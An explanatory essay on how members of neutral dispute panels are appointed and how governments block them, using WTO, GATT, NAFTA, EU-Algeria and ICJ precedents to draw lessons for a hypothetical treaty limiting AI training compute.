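# Neutral review panels for international AI agreements: how members are appointed and how deadlock is avoided

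## What does a neutral compliance panel do, and how is one appointed?

A neutral compliance panel is a small group, usually three or five people, that decides whether a government has kept an international agreement. Governments use such panels mostly in trade disputes, where lawyers often call them arbitral tribunals. In most systems, no panel exists until a dispute arises and someone appoints its members, so the appointment rules largely determine whether a government that asks for a panel will get one. Any treaty that limited the development of advanced AI would have the same problem.

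Suppose that states A and B have agreed not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call such a limit a compute threshold in *How to Catch a GPU*. In March, A's analysts notice that a data centre in B has drawn close to full power for ten weeks, and A accuses B of an undeclared training run. B replies that the chips were serving an existing model to customers. Under the agreement, a panel of three settles disputes. A appoints one member, B appoints another, and the two governments agree on the third. A appoints a retired judge, but B appoints nobody. The negotiators included no rule for what happens when a state fails to appoint a member, so the panel never forms, and B may have a finished model by the summer.

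In this dispute, A is the complainant, the party that alleges a breach, and B is the respondent, the party accused. Each member of the panel, such as A's retired judge, is a panelist. The missing third member would be the chair, who presides and whom neither side chooses alone. If the other two panelists each favour the government that appointed them, the chair's vote decides the case. A is worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may not in two years.

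### Finding facts, judging and responding

If A suspects B of a breach, three things must happen before B faces any consequence. The first is verification, which means gathering evidence, for instance by reading power meters, inspecting chips or interviewing staff. The second is judging whether the evidence amounts to a breach, and this is mainly what panels do. The third is deciding on the response, which might be a sanction, a matching breach by A or a demand that B shut the data centre down.

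Sources differ on where verification ends and where judgement and enforcement begin. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), an arms control handbook from UNIDIR and VERTIC, defines verification broadly, from collecting information through to judging compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines it more modestly, as giving one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates detecting violations from enforcement and cites the nuclear precedent, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance, then refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Koopmanschap and Barten put dispute resolution and penalties under one institution and technical checks under another heading. Neither of these last two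 papers has a separate category for judging compliance, the job A and B have left undone, which is understandable given the papers' technical focus.

Better sensors would not eliminate that job. Baker and colleagues point out that verification methods often rely on sampling and approximation, so small violations can be hard to tell from statistical noise. An inspector might report that B's power use fits a training run better than it fits customer traffic. Someone must then decide whether that evidence meets the standard of proof for a breach. If B later combined two runs from separate sites, someone would also have to decide what the treaty means by a run. If no neutral body decides these questions, each government will decide them for itself. Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, whom *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) quotes on nuclear disarmament, warned that without information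 from verification, a few national intelligence agencies would decide on compliance.

In practice panels also do some fact-finding. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a panel must assess the facts objectively as well as the law. It may question outside experts and ask anyone for information, though it has no inspectors. The panel has a much smaller role in responding to a violation. It recommends that the losing government bring its measure into line with WTO rules, and the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all the member governments sit, adopts the report and can authorise the winner to retaliate.

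### From complaint to panel

Most of the evidence on appointment rules comes from trade. Falls (2022), in *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement*, surveyed the dispute settlement procedures in regional trade agreements, of which nearly 400 were in force. More than 250 of these agreements provide for panels of some kind, but governments have never used the vast majority of these procedures. Falls documents each of the following terms in at least one treaty or dispute.

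| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Roster | A list of approved people, which governments draw up before any dispute and from which they may or must choose panelists | Under the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, each government may name up to ten people |
| Peremptory challenge | A right to reject a proposed panelist without giving a reason | Under NAFTA, the USMCA's predecessor, a government could reject any nominee who was not on the roster |
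| Reverse selection | A rule under which each party chooses panelists from among the other party's citizens | In a NAFTA dispute between Mexico and the United States, Mexico chose two Americans and the United States two Mexicans |
| Selection by lot | A random draw, either of a panelist or of the party or official who will choose one | Under the EU's agreement with Singapore, if the roster of chairs is incomplete, a draw among former WTO appeal judges produces the chair |
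| Appointing authority | A person or institution with the power to appoint panelists when the parties do not | China and New Zealand gave this power to the WTO's Director-General |
| Default rule | What happens automatically when a party misses a deadline or refuses to act | Under the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific states, the complainant may fill the respondent's empty seat from the respondent's own list |
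| Negative consensus | A rule under which a step goes ahead unless everyone, including the party that wants it, agrees to stop it | The WTO creates a panel unless its members, complainant included, agree not to |
| Panel blocking | Preventing or long delaying the formation of a panel by refusing to take part in a step that needs one's cooperation | The United States rebuffed Mexico's attempts to form a NAFTA panel on sugar for 16 months |

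The process usually starts with consultations. At the WTO, the respondent has 10 days to reply to a request for talks and 30 days to begin them. If there is no settlement after 60 days, or 20 days in urgent cases such as those over perishable goods, the complainant may ask for a panel. If the respondent ignores the request for talks, the complainant can ask for a panel without waiting out that period.

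That step is the request for a panel, which the respondent can delay only once at the WTO. According to a paper from the Cato Institute (2019), the respondent may block the request at the first meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, but the panel goes ahead at the second. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that came before the WTO, governments made such decisions by ordinary consensus, so a respondent could stop a case from starting by objecting.

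The next step is appointing each side's panelists, and in many regional agreements a respondent does the most damage here by staying silent. The time limits vary, from 20 days under the CPTPP to two months under the EU's agreement with Algeria, but what happens after the deadline matters more than its length. If a side has not appointed its panelist by then, the case stops unless a default rule or an appointing authority fills the seat. At the WTO, the secretariat proposes the panelists instead of each government appointing its own. Governments may oppose the proposed names only for compelling reasons, and citizens of the disputing states cannot serve unless both sides consent. If the parties have not agreed after 20 days, either one can ask the Director-General to choose the panel, which should take another 10 days.

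Choosing the chair again requires agreement, either between the governments or between the two panelists already appointed. Under NAFTA, the chair was chosen first. The governments had 15 days to agree, after which a draw decided which of them would choose, and that government had five days to pick someone who was not its own citizen. *USMCA*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes a similar rule in the newer agreement, under which a government chosen by lot may select the chair. For one type of USMCA case, the USMCA Secretariat gives a coin toss as an example of such a draw. The CPTPP has a longer series of fallbacks. Falls calculates that a respondent who refuses to take part can make the choice of chair last up to 60 days before the final random draw, and the complainant cannot speed it up.

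A party may also challenge a proposed panelist. Under the EU's agreement with Singapore, a government that objects to a panelist from the roster has to show a breach of the code of conduct. A peremptory challenge requires no such proof, so unless the treaty limits these challenges, the process depends on the other side not overusing them. Vetting candidates takes time even when both sides act in good faith. Falls cites the trade lawyer David Gantz, who doubted that NAFTA's 30 days were enough to confirm that candidates were available and had no conflicts of interest.

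Once the panel exists, the respondent's cooperation matters less, although the panel will still want the respondent's evidence. A WTO panel should fix its timetable within about a week and report within six months, or three in urgent cases. With two months for talks and one for appointments, the WTO's limits total nine months before any appeal, not counting the wait for meetings. The limits for urgent cases total a little under five months. Baker and colleagues note that frontier AI development tends to take multiple months, so B could finish its model before a panel reported, even if B met every deadline. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns of the same difficulty.

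### Panels for one case and standing bodies

Governments can avoid much of this sequence by appointing the judges in advance to a standing body, a court or committee whose members serve fixed terms and hear whatever cases arise. The WTO's rules provide for both temporary and standing bodies. Its panels form for one dispute and then dissolve, while its standing Appellate Body hears appeals on points of law. The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members on four-year terms, three of whom sit on any one case.

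Standing bodies and single-case panels differ largely in when the governments exercise their control. Members of a standing body take their seats before anyone knows who the next respondent will be, so B cannot stop a case by leaving its own seat empty or pick a panelist with that case in mind. Another advantage of a single-case panel is that the parties can match its skills to the dispute. A dispute over computing records, for example, might call for engineers as well as lawyers. A standing body still needs successors when terms expire. The Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 after the United States persistently objected to new appointments.

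### Never, too late, or without acceptance

In the worst case, the panel never forms. The EU had complained since 2015 about Algerian restrictions on trade, and in March 2021 it appointed a panelist and invited Algeria to appoint another within two months. By October 2022, Algeria had not done so. Falls does not treat this as a proven case of blocking, because the two sides were still holding technical talks, but the agreement had no default rule for filling the seat, so Algeria could have delayed the panel indefinitely.

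In an older dispute, from the 1980s, the United States and the European Communities could not agree on what kind of panel should examine a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. The United States wanted technical experts, and the Europeans wanted a mix of experts and lawyers. The United States put a 100% tariff on European food products, then refused to allow a panel on the tariff unless the Europeans accepted a technical panel on the beef ban. They never did, and the tariff panel never formed. Governments in an AI dispute could easily have the same argument. Other failures must go unrecorded because, as Falls observes, a government that expects its opponent to block a panel may never file a complaint.

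A panel can also form too late to be of much use. Under the EU's agreement with a group of southern African states, a panel should be in place within 25 days of the request. In a dispute over limits on poultry imports, it took nearly 20 months. Obstruction accounts for only part of that delay, because both sides agreed to suspend the process in April 2020 as the pandemic spread. The EU wanted to resume in November, and by its account the southern African side then withheld its panelist and rejected a candidate for chair. All three panelists had been identified by early March 2021, but the panel was not formally established until late November.

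Sometimes the appointment rules produce a panel and the panel reports, but the losing side does not accept the result. Respondents under the GATT more often let a panel do its work and then blocked the adoption of its report. The problem returned in a new form when the WTO's Appellate Body was left with no working members, because a panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending and no one was left to decide appeals. By June 2022, losing governments had appealed 14 panel reports "into the void", as trade lawyers put it.

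Delay usually helps the respondent. WTO rules make withdrawal of the offending measure the first objective, and compensation is voluntary and temporary, so a government that loses after two years normally owes nothing for those two years. It may also get a "reasonable period" to comply, with a guideline of up to 15 months, while the complainant's exporters keep losing sales. An AI dispute would probably make the imbalance worse, since a government can repeal a tariff but cannot undo a training run. It could delete the model, but everyone would have to trust that no copy remained. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that arms control violations must come to light early enough for other states to respond. Even if a violation is detected early, a slow judgement can use up the time they have to do so.

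But a respondent that has done nothing wrong may want a quick ruling to clear its name, and a complainant may hold back because talks are going well. A respondent also has less reason to delay when the complainant is ready to retaliate without a ruling, as Mexico eventually did over sugar.

### Control and certainty

Every rule in the sequence divides control between the parties and someone or something else. Giving the parties more control tends to make them more willing to accept the panel, but it also makes it less certain that there will be one. If A and B must agree on all three panelists, neither can easily call the panel biased, but either can prevent it from being formed. If an outside official appoints all three, the panel will exist as long as the official acts, but the losing party can say that strangers decided a question of national security.

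Falls concludes that effective procedures either let the complainant proceed alone or put the respondent at a disadvantage if it stays away. The poultry dispute offers some support for the second method. Three days after the EU asked the chair of the joint trade committee to fill the empty seat, the southern African side appointed its own panelist, preferring its own choice to someone else's. But this is only one case, about trade in poultry. A government hiding a frontier model might willingly give up its seat if the vacancy gave it a reason to reject the ruling.

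Some governments may also have wanted the gaps. EU trade agreements from before 2000 favoured diplomacy over binding judgement, and Falls thinks default rules were deliberately left out of the Mediterranean agreements. If negotiators insist on closing every such gap in an AI treaty, a state they need could refuse to sign unless it keeps a way to stop the panel.

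## How can one government stop a panel from being formed?

A government can usually prevent a panel in two ways. It can refuse to appoint its own panelist, as B did in the data centre dispute, if the treaty lacks a default rule. It can also withhold its consent if the member governments must jointly decide to create a panel. NAFTA's peremptory challenges allowed a mixture of the two, since a government could take part in the process and still reject every name. A government can use any of these methods without leaving the treaty or even defending its conduct.

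### Refusing to appoint

In 1950, the International Court of Justice considered outright refusal to appoint a panel member, in a case about the peace treaties between the Allies and Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The treaties obliged the three governments to respect human rights, and by 1949 several Allied powers were accusing them of violations. Under each treaty, a dispute went first to the heads of three diplomatic missions. If they did not resolve it within two months, either side could take it to a commission of three. Each side would appoint one representative, and the two sides would agree on a third member from another country. If they did not agree within a month, either side could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint the third member. The treaties had no rule for a side that never appointed its own representative.

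The three governments denied that any dispute existed and appointed nobody, so the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In its *Advisory Opinion Concerning the Interpretation of Peace Treaties* (March 1950), the Court held by eleven votes to three that the governments had a duty to appoint members. Thirty days later, none had done so. The General Assembly had foreseen this and had also asked whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member at the Allied side's request, so that the commission could start work with two members.

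In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)* (1950), the International Court of Justice concluded, by eleven votes to two, that the UN Secretary-General could not appoint a panel's third member when one government refused to appoint its own representative. The Court relied first on the order of steps in the clause, under which each side appoints its representative, the two sides try to agree on a third member, and only then may the Secretary-General choose one. It conceded that the literal words did not completely rule out a different order, but it read the Secretary-General's power strictly because that power came only from the parties' agreement. The parties had authorized him to settle a disagreement over the third member, but not to deal with a government that refused to cooperate at all, which the Court called a much more serious case.

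The judges also doubted that a two-member commission would be useful. The treaties provided for majority decisions, but two members can decide only if they agree, so the Allied representative could have prevented any ruling. The Court added that such a commission would carry less moral authority than a full one. It accepted that the three governments were responsible for breaching their duty to appoint, but held that the breach did not enlarge the Secretary-General's powers, because the Court's job was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

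The United States and the United Kingdom pointed to earlier tribunals that kept working and gave binding rulings after one side withdrew its member. The Court replied that those tribunals had been validly set up, whereas this commission had never been formed.

Read (1950), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Read*, found it inconceivable that the Allies had agreed to a procedure that any one of the accused governments could disable by itself. In his view, "third member" meant a neutral person, as in "third party", regardless of the order of appointment. The only condition for the Secretary-General to act was that a month had passed without agreement on that person, and this condition had been met. Read считал appointing a member a privilege, which a government gave up by leaving its seat empty and could reclaim at any time by appointing someone. He also used the withdrawal cases against the majority,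 arguing that if a tribunal could hear evidence and give judgment with a member missing, it could surely complete its opening formalities that way.

Judge Azevedo, in the other dissent from the International Court of Justice's opinion, compared the clause with another in the same treaties. For certain economic disputes, a commission with equal numbers from each side sat first, and a third member joined only if the commission had not reached agreement after three months. The drafters therefore knew how to make the third member wait for the others when they wanted to. Azevedo admitted that a commission of two would give the Allied representative a kind of veto, but the absent government could end it at any time by appointing its own member.

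The dissenters probably explained the clause's purpose better. Judge Read also predicted that a government would have little reason to stay away once the Secretary-General had acted, and the majority did not answer him. The southern African side's sudden appointment in the poultry dispute, 70 years later, fits that prediction. The majority's worry about a panel of two is harder to dismiss, because the accused governments would have faced their accuser's representative and the Secretary-General's appointee. Whichever side was right, the vote was lopsided, and treaty drafters cannot count on a court to supply a missing default rule. One more sentence in the treaties, naming someone to fill an empty seat, would have been enough.

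The Court did not expect the problem to come up often. It reasoned that each government normally wants its own member on the panel and must be presumed to keep its treaty obligations. Read knew of no earlier case in which a government had escaped arbitration just by not appointing a member.

### Algeria's empty seat

One government can block a panel more easily under the EU's agreement with Algeria, in force since 2005, than it could under the peace treaties. The agreement's disputes clause, Article 100, has no default rule for filling an empty seat. According to Baroncini, a scholar of EU trade law, it also leaves the choice of the third panelist to the Association Council, a joint body of the two sides. Under the peace treaties, an outsider chose the third member if the parties disagreed. Under Article 100, a respondent that filled its own seat could probably still hold up the choice of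 the third panelist.

The EU brought its first case to the Association Council in June 2020. It objected to Algerian import bans on products including cars, a complicated licensing system and extra duties of 30% to 200%. In December the EU proposed a decision that would require Algeria to change these rules and allow the EU to suspend trade concessions if Algeria did not. Algeria did not react, so the EU appointed its panelist in March 2021. Algeria left its seat empty.

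The EU's move had some effect. Baroncini reports that talks intensified and that Algeria removed some of the measures, though it then introduced new ones. No ruling is known to have followed. *EU initiates second dispute settlement procedure with Algeria over trade restrictions* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields published more than three years after the EU's appointment, notes that there was no public report of the outcome.

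By then the EU had made a second complaint, in June 2024, about restrictions that Algeria had introduced since 2021. One stopped Algerian banks from handling payments for imported marble and ceramics, and another froze payments for trade with Spain. On 16 July 2025 the European Commission announced that it would take this dispute to a panel too. Agence Europe's *EU calls for arbitration panel within framework of trade agreement with Algiers* (2025) reported that a year of consultations had been fruitless.

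The next day, Algeria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the decision hasty and unilateral, and said there had been only two consultation meetings in two months. It said that six of the eight points in dispute were close to being resolved and that the EU had never formally answered its proposals on the other two. According to *Argelia pide a la UE convocar sesión del Consejo de Asociación*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, Algeria asked for a meeting of the Association Council and argued that only the Council could judge whether consultations had failed. The Council, which would also have to choose the third panelist, had not met for five years, and Algeria's foreign minister was its president that year.

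Algeria's two-month deadline to make its appointment expired in September 2025, and it is unclear whether Algeria met it. Relations were friendly for part of 2026, when the EU's ambassador in Algiers, interviewed by Meslem in *Rapprochement With EU Member States Bolsters Relations With Brussels*, called them "very good, solid, and open" and welcomed a thaw between Algeria and France. But in late July, Algeria imposed an unannounced, near-total ban on French imports, according to diplomats quoted in France 24's *France asks Brussels to examine Algeria's non-compliance of EU association agreement*.

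In November, France asked the Commission to examine whether the EU could take measures against Algeria under the agreement, according to Africanews' *France escalates Algeria trade dispute to EU-level* (2026). Neither news report mentions a panel. The French request appears to rest on Article 104, which allows a side that believes the other has broken the agreement to take "appropriate measures". That side must normally give the Association Council the relevant information first, but it does not need a ruling. This remedy depends on the EU's own judgement of Algeria's conduct, and France requested it more than five years after the EU appointed its first panelist.

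Algeria's silence is only part of the explanation. The EU also chose to keep negotiating after March 2021 and won some concessions by doing so, but it had no panel to turn to if the talks failed. Baroncini points out that Algeria is not a WTO member, so Article 100 was the only procedure the EU could use.

### Withholding consent

Governments blocked panels differently under the GATT, using a power that was not in the treaty. The treaty provided for majority votes, but from 1968, as Falls recounts, the member governments made their decisions by consensus, which let respondents (the governments facing complaints) veto panels. For most of the GATT's history, respondents did not use this veto to stop a case from starting. The legal scholar Robert Hudec, on whose work Falls draws, described it as established practice that a complainant who wanted a panel got one.

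That restraint weakened in the 1980s. Between May 1985 and April 1989, respondents blocked or delayed panels requested by eight complainants. Falls describes four disputes from this period in some detail, and in all four the United States held up a panel on its own measures.

The United States did not always use its veto to stop a case altogether. When Nicaragua complained about American trade restrictions, the United States refused to accept a panel until Nicaragua agreed that the panel would not examine the American defence under the GATT's national security exception. In the hormones dispute, the United States used its veto to bargain over the kind of panel that would examine the European beef ban. When Finland challenged the way the United States had bought an Antarctic research vessel, the United States blocked the panel and proposed more talks. Finland agreed and eventually dropped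 its request.

Brazil's case shows how a government could benefit from delaying a panel. The United States had put a 100% tariff on certain Brazilian products because Brazil did not protect American companies' pharmaceutical patents. Brazil asked for a panel in August 1988. The United States blocked the request until February 1989, when it gave way after more than 60 countries spoke in favour of a panel. The two governments then argued over the panel's terms of reference, meaning the questions it would answer, and its members were not named until September 1989, 13 months after the request. The United States withdrew the tariff in July 1990, but only after Brazil had committed to new patent legislation. Brazil then withdrew its complaint.

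Hudec thought the tariffs in the hormones and Brazil cases clearly violated GATT rules. If he was right, the United States used an illegal tariff to get Brazil to change its law while delaying the panel that could have ruled against the tariff. Pressure from 60 governments did get the panel created, which suggests that blocking a panel strains a government's relations with others. But few complainants can count on that much support, and even with it, creating the panel took six months.

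By 1988 most GATT members wanted to limit the blocking of panels, although they still wanted to keep consensus for adopting a panel's report. Reforms in April 1989 made several steps automatic without clearly removing the veto over panels. The veto was clearly removed only by the WTO's rule of negative consensus, under which the complainant's own support is enough to create a panel. Lester (2020), in *Can Interim Appeal Arbitration Preserve the WTO Dispute System?*, explains that the adoption of reports is automatic in practice for the same reason, because the winner will always be in favour.

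In return for giving up that second veto, governments got an Appellate Body to check panel reports. Lester recounts that some negotiators wanted this check because they feared automatic adoption would turn bad reports into law. The United States later gained a new veto by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body.

Negative consensus guarantees that the WTO will create a panel, but the panel still needs members. The Director-General's power to choose the panelists prevents a respondent from arguing about names indefinitely. An AI agreement would need both rules. With only two parties, negative consensus would let A start a case without B's permission, but that would help little if B could then refuse to fill its seat on the panel.

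### Are the gaps mistakes?

Judge Read thought the drafters of the peace treaties had relied on international courts to read the clause in a way that made it work, and had not been careless. The majority said that refusals to appoint a member were rare and that drafters seldom planned for them. Under either explanation the gap was excusable in the 1940s, but since July 1950 any negotiator who looked up the law would have known that a court might not fill it.

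Some treaties have no rule for what happens if a party never appoints its own panelist. Falls finds this gap in US agreements with Oman and Bahrain and in Turkish agreements with Chile and Malaysia, though all four have a rule for choosing the chair if the parties disagree. Falls is unsure whether anyone intended the gap. It seems at least as likely that drafters copied it from other treaties, since a government that wanted a way to block a panel would have had little reason to guarantee that a chair could be chosen.

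Falls considers the gaps in the EU's older agreements deliberate, but the EU later became dissatisfied with that choice. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision concluding a Protocol* (2010), which dealt with Egypt, the European Commission complained that the respondent could easily block the procedures in the EU's Mediterranean agreements. It had been negotiating replacements since 2006. Under the Egyptian draft, if the parties had not agreed on a panel within 15 days, either could have all three members drawn by lot from a list. The European Commission (2010) prepared a similar text with Morocco.

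Algeria's agreement still had no such rule in 2022. Leaving a gap to close later has a serious drawback, because closing it then requires the consent of a government that may be benefiting from it.

There are still two arguments for letting a government block a panel. The first is that governments sign more readily if they know that nobody can judge them against their will. Lester, who favours automatic rulings, accepts that a legal system has to push governments to comply while respecting their sovereignty, and that governments should decide how much power to give up. For example, a state might let foreign inspectors into its data centres only if it could stop a panel from ruling on what they found. The second argument is that talks can succeed where a ruling would only make the two sides less willing to compromise. Algeria did remove some barriers after March 2021, and Falls notes that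 the vast majority of GATT cases ended well even though respondents could have blocked them.

The first argument is plausible but hard to confirm. No state in these disputes is known to have signed only because of the gap. Egypt and Morocco initialled drafts that removed it, and every government in the WTO has accepted negative consensus. Trade may be a poor guide to AI agreements, though, because a government willing to risk losing a case about poultry may not take the same risk with its most advanced AI systems. In the Nicaraguan case, the United States insisted on keeping the security question from the panel.

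The GATT's good record leaves out complaints that governments never brought because they expected the respondent to block them. NAFTA gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Panels under its main procedure for disputes between governments issued three reports between 1996 and 2001. After the United States blocked the panel on sugar, the three governments stopped using the procedure. Between 2006 and 2017 they took five disputes to the WTO that they could have brought under NAFTA. The USMCA fixed the appointment rules, and its members brought three disputes in just over a year, starting in May 2021.

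This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Governments have generally preferred the WTO even when a regional agreement was available, but by 2021 the WTO had lost its working appeal body, which gave them a reason to use regional agreements instead. Canada, Mexico and the United States also had more than one procedure to choose from, whereas A and B would have only one, like the EU and Algeria. If A expected B to block it, A might never make a formal accusation.

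Blocking a panel does not necessarily keep the parties talking, either. The United States imposed its tariff on European food after it failed to get the panel it wanted, and France is now asking for measures against Algeria.

If a state will not join an AI agreement without a way out, negotiators could at least write one into the text. Read observed that arms limitation treaties often contained express escape clauses, which protected governments acting in good faith from those acting in bad faith. By contrast, only a government that broke its duty to appoint could take advantage of the gap in the peace treaties. A right to withdraw after several months' notice would have a drawback, since B might use it, but A would know that B was leaving and when A could lift its own limit on training. If B instead stays in the agreement and leaves its seat empty, A has to either keep the limit or break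 it because of an accusation that nobody has judged.

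## Do fixed rosters prevent deadlock or cause it?

The peace treaties of the 1940s and the EU's agreement with Algeria had no rule for an empty seat. Under NAFTA, if a government failed to choose its panelists, a draw from a roster filled its seats. But when Mexico asked for a panel on its sugar complaint in August 2000, there was apparently no roster to draw from, and the United States kept the complaint from reaching a panel.

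Rosters let governments check candidates' qualifications and conflicts of interest before anyone knows what the first dispute will be about, and in principle each side has already accepted everyone on the list. Falls explains that this should mean fewer challenges and fewer candidates who turn the job down. But a roster can cause deadlock if other appointment rules depend on it and any one government can block its creation.

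### How NAFTA's roster worked

Chapter 20 of NAFTA provided five-member panels for disputes between its three governments. After the chair was chosen, by agreement or through the draw between the two governments, each side had 15 days to choose two panelists from the other side's citizens. If a government chose nobody, a draw among roster members of the required nationality filled its two seats.

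NAFTA required its governments to draw up a roster of up to 30 people by 1 January 1994, the day the agreement took effect. They had to appoint the members by consensus, for renewable three-year terms. Panelists would normally come from this roster. A government could propose someone else, but the other side then had 15 days to reject that person by peremptory challenge.

A roster limits how far either side can block appointments by challenging candidates. If the United States rejects someone who is not on the roster, Mexico can choose someone who is, whom the United States cannot challenge in this way. If the United States chooses nobody, a draw from the roster fills its seats. Without a roster, neither protection works. Either side can reject candidates indefinitely, because none of them is on a roster, and there are no names to draw. According to the Congressional Research Service, the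 United States argued in the sugar dispute that without a roster the two sides could not apply any of the other rules on appointing panelists.

Any of the three governments could cause this by doing nothing. Terms lasted only three years, so the governments had to agree on the whole list repeatedly. Canada had to consent even to a roster that only Mexico and the United States would use.

The governments struggled to keep a roster in place. *Cargill, Inc. v. United Mexican States*, a 2009 award by a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre for investors' claims against governments, gives a dated history. The roster had 15 names in 1998 and lapsed some time afterwards. The governments discussed enlarging it at least six times between March 1997 and June 2004, and agreed on all 30 names in November 2006. By 2009 that roster had lapsed too, and they never replaced it. The status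 of the early list is somewhat unclear. Falls cites the trade lawyer David Gantz, who thought the governments had agreed on a roster informally in the 1990s without ever adopting or publishing it.

The tribunal pointed out that NAFTA called for "up to 30" names, so a shorter list would have met the requirement. A few names from each country, renewed on time, would have kept the draw working. None of the six recorded discussions took place during the 16 months when Mexico was trying to get its panel on sugar.

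### The sugar dispute

The dispute concerned a side letter on sugar that American and Mexican negotiators initialled in English and Spanish in November 1993, shortly before NAFTA went to the US Congress. Mexico later alleged that the American version contained a phrase to which it had never agreed. Without that phrase, Mexico would have had the right from October 2000 to export its entire sugar surplus to the United States if it had produced a surplus two years running. A panel could have decided which text was binding. Mexico requested consultations in March 1998 and a panel on 17 August 2000, about six weeks before the disputed right would have taken effect.

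A month later, Mexico's section of the NAFTA Secretariat asked the American section to appoint the panelists. The Secretariat had no neutral central office; each government ran its own section, and the respondent's section administered the case. The American section did not act. In October Mexico proposed a chair. The United States rejected the candidate in November and promised to propose its own later that month, but did not. Mexico sent two reminders, and in December an American trade official replied that the matter had gone to a political level and that he had no authority to propose panelists. The following August, another American official told a Mexican delegation that the sugar industry was putting heavy pressure on his government and that Mexico would do better to negotiate.

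Falls describes the American tactic as the repeated use of the peremptory challenge. The chronology in the ICSID award, which Mexico and the company suing it compiled together, records only one rejected candidate, for chair, and then a year in which the United States proposed nobody. The chronology may be incomplete, because the United States was not a party to that case and did not help compile it. If it is roughly right, the United States hardly needed its unlimited veto, because Mexico had no way to proceed once the United States stopped replying. Mexico could have demanded the draw over the chair, which did not require a roster. However, NAFTA named nobody to conduct the draw, and even if Mexico had won, the United States could have rejected its choice for not being on a roster.

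On 31 December 2001, Mexico's Chamber of Deputies passed a 20% tax on soft drinks that contained any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax was aimed at American corn syrup, and the government announced the same day that importers of the syrup would need permits. The United States successfully challenged Mexico's measures at the WTO, and American companies won claims against Mexico under NAFTA's separate chapter on investment. Mexico lost these cases over its response without ever getting a ruling on its own complaint.

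According to Mexico, the sugar case stayed blocked even after the roster was filled in 2006, although Falls says a full roster would have ruled out the earlier tactics. In April 2008 Mexico told the ICSID tribunal that the United States was still refusing to let the dispute go to a panel, and that Mexico had given up after nearly eight years. The award does not explain how the United States refused. If Mexico was right, having 30 names on the roster was not enough by itself, perhaps because someone still had to conduct the draw and the American section was in charge of the case. A ruling would have been worth little by then anyway, because NAFTA's limits on Mexican sugar were due to end that autumn.

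Governments brought few cases under Chapter 20 after the sugar dispute. Lester and Manak (2018), in *The fundamental flaw in the new NAFTA deal*, counted 18 complaints from 1995 to mid-2000 but only four from 2001 to October 2018, none of which reached a panel. They admit that the cause is hard to prove, since the governments may simply have had fewer grievances. But these governments took five disputes to the WTO instead, which is evidence against that explanation.

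### Three ways to repair a roster

The first version of the USMCA, which the three governments agreed in 2018, did little to fix the problem. It kept the consensus rule and changed the roster's duration from fixed three-year terms to at least three years or until the governments made a new one. *Panel Appointments and Rosters in the New NAFTA*, a post on a trade law blog, called this a small tweak. The change would have helped if the governments had chosen long terms, but nothing obliged them to. They fixed the problem in a 2019 protocol of amendment. An official who helped negotiate the USMCA for the United States recalls in Brookings' *The USMCA dispute settlement mechanism has been successful* (2026) that all three governments wanted to stop panel blocking, though their 2018 text had left it possible.

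The CPTPP and recent EU agreements deal with the same problem differently. The table compares their rules with the USMCA's, using the EU's agreement with Canada (CETA) as the European example.

| Situation | USMCA | CPTPP | CETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governments cannot agree on a roster | Each government names up to ten people, and after a month without consensus everyone they have named is on the roster | Each government has a list of its own, so only the roster of chairs is shared | The proposed names can stand in for a roster |
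| The respondent does not fill its seats | A draw from the roster fills them, and if the respondent stays away from the draw, the complainant chooses from the roster | After 20 days, the complainant chooses from the respondent's list | After 10 days, either side can ask the chair of the joint committee to draw panelists from the roster within five working days |
| The respondent has never named anyone | Each side proposes candidates for this one case, and if the respondent proposes none, only the complainant's remain | The complainant chooses from the roster of chairs, or if there is none, a random draw picks one of three people whom the complainant proposes | The draw includes everyone whom either side has proposed for the roster |

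Under the USMCA, one willing government is enough to create a roster. *The NAFTA/USMCA Panel Blocking Issue Looks Like It Has Been Fixed (Probably)*, another post on the same blog, interprets the amended text to mean that if one government names nobody, the roster consists of the people the others name. The protocol also removed the trade ministers' commission from panel creation, which closed another possible way to block a panel. A respondent that refuses to take part in any step can end up facing five panelists chosen by the complainant.

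The blog post describes a case the amended text did not settle. Suppose Canada and Mexico each name ten people, the United States names none, and the United States then files a complaint. Some of the rules require American panelists, but the roster would have no Americans. The amended text left this to rules of procedure that the governments had not yet written, so in January 2020 the Congressional Research Service thought it was too early to say whether the amendment would work. Under the rules later adopted, as quoted in Brookings' *Developments in USMCA dispute settlement* (2024), each side proposes four candidates for a panel of five, and at least two of the four must not be its own citizens. That should produce candidates of both nationalities even if one government has ignored the roster for years.

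Under the CPTPP and CETA, a panel can be formed even if the roster is never established. CETA's rule is the simplest to add to an older treaty. A complainant can propose names for the roster when it files its case, which gives the respondent a reason to propose names too. Under the CPTPP, the complainant's candidates are a last resort, and they are unlikely to be needed because the members agreed on a roster of chairs within a year of entry into force. Falls thinks that if a respondent did not take part, the panel would most likely consist of the complainant's choice and two people from that roster.

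The long series of fallbacks may be deliberate. *Access to Trade Justice* (Lester, Manak and Arpas, 2018), which looks for lessons for NAFTA in CETA, the EU's agreement with Japan and the CPTPP's predecessor, says drafters made such rules complicated on purpose, to give governments a reason to agree on a list in the first place. It therefore suggests there is a case for not making the fallbacks too easy to use. This argument has some force if both governments expect to bring complaints at some point, but a government that expects only to be accused would probably welcome a fallback that was hard to use.

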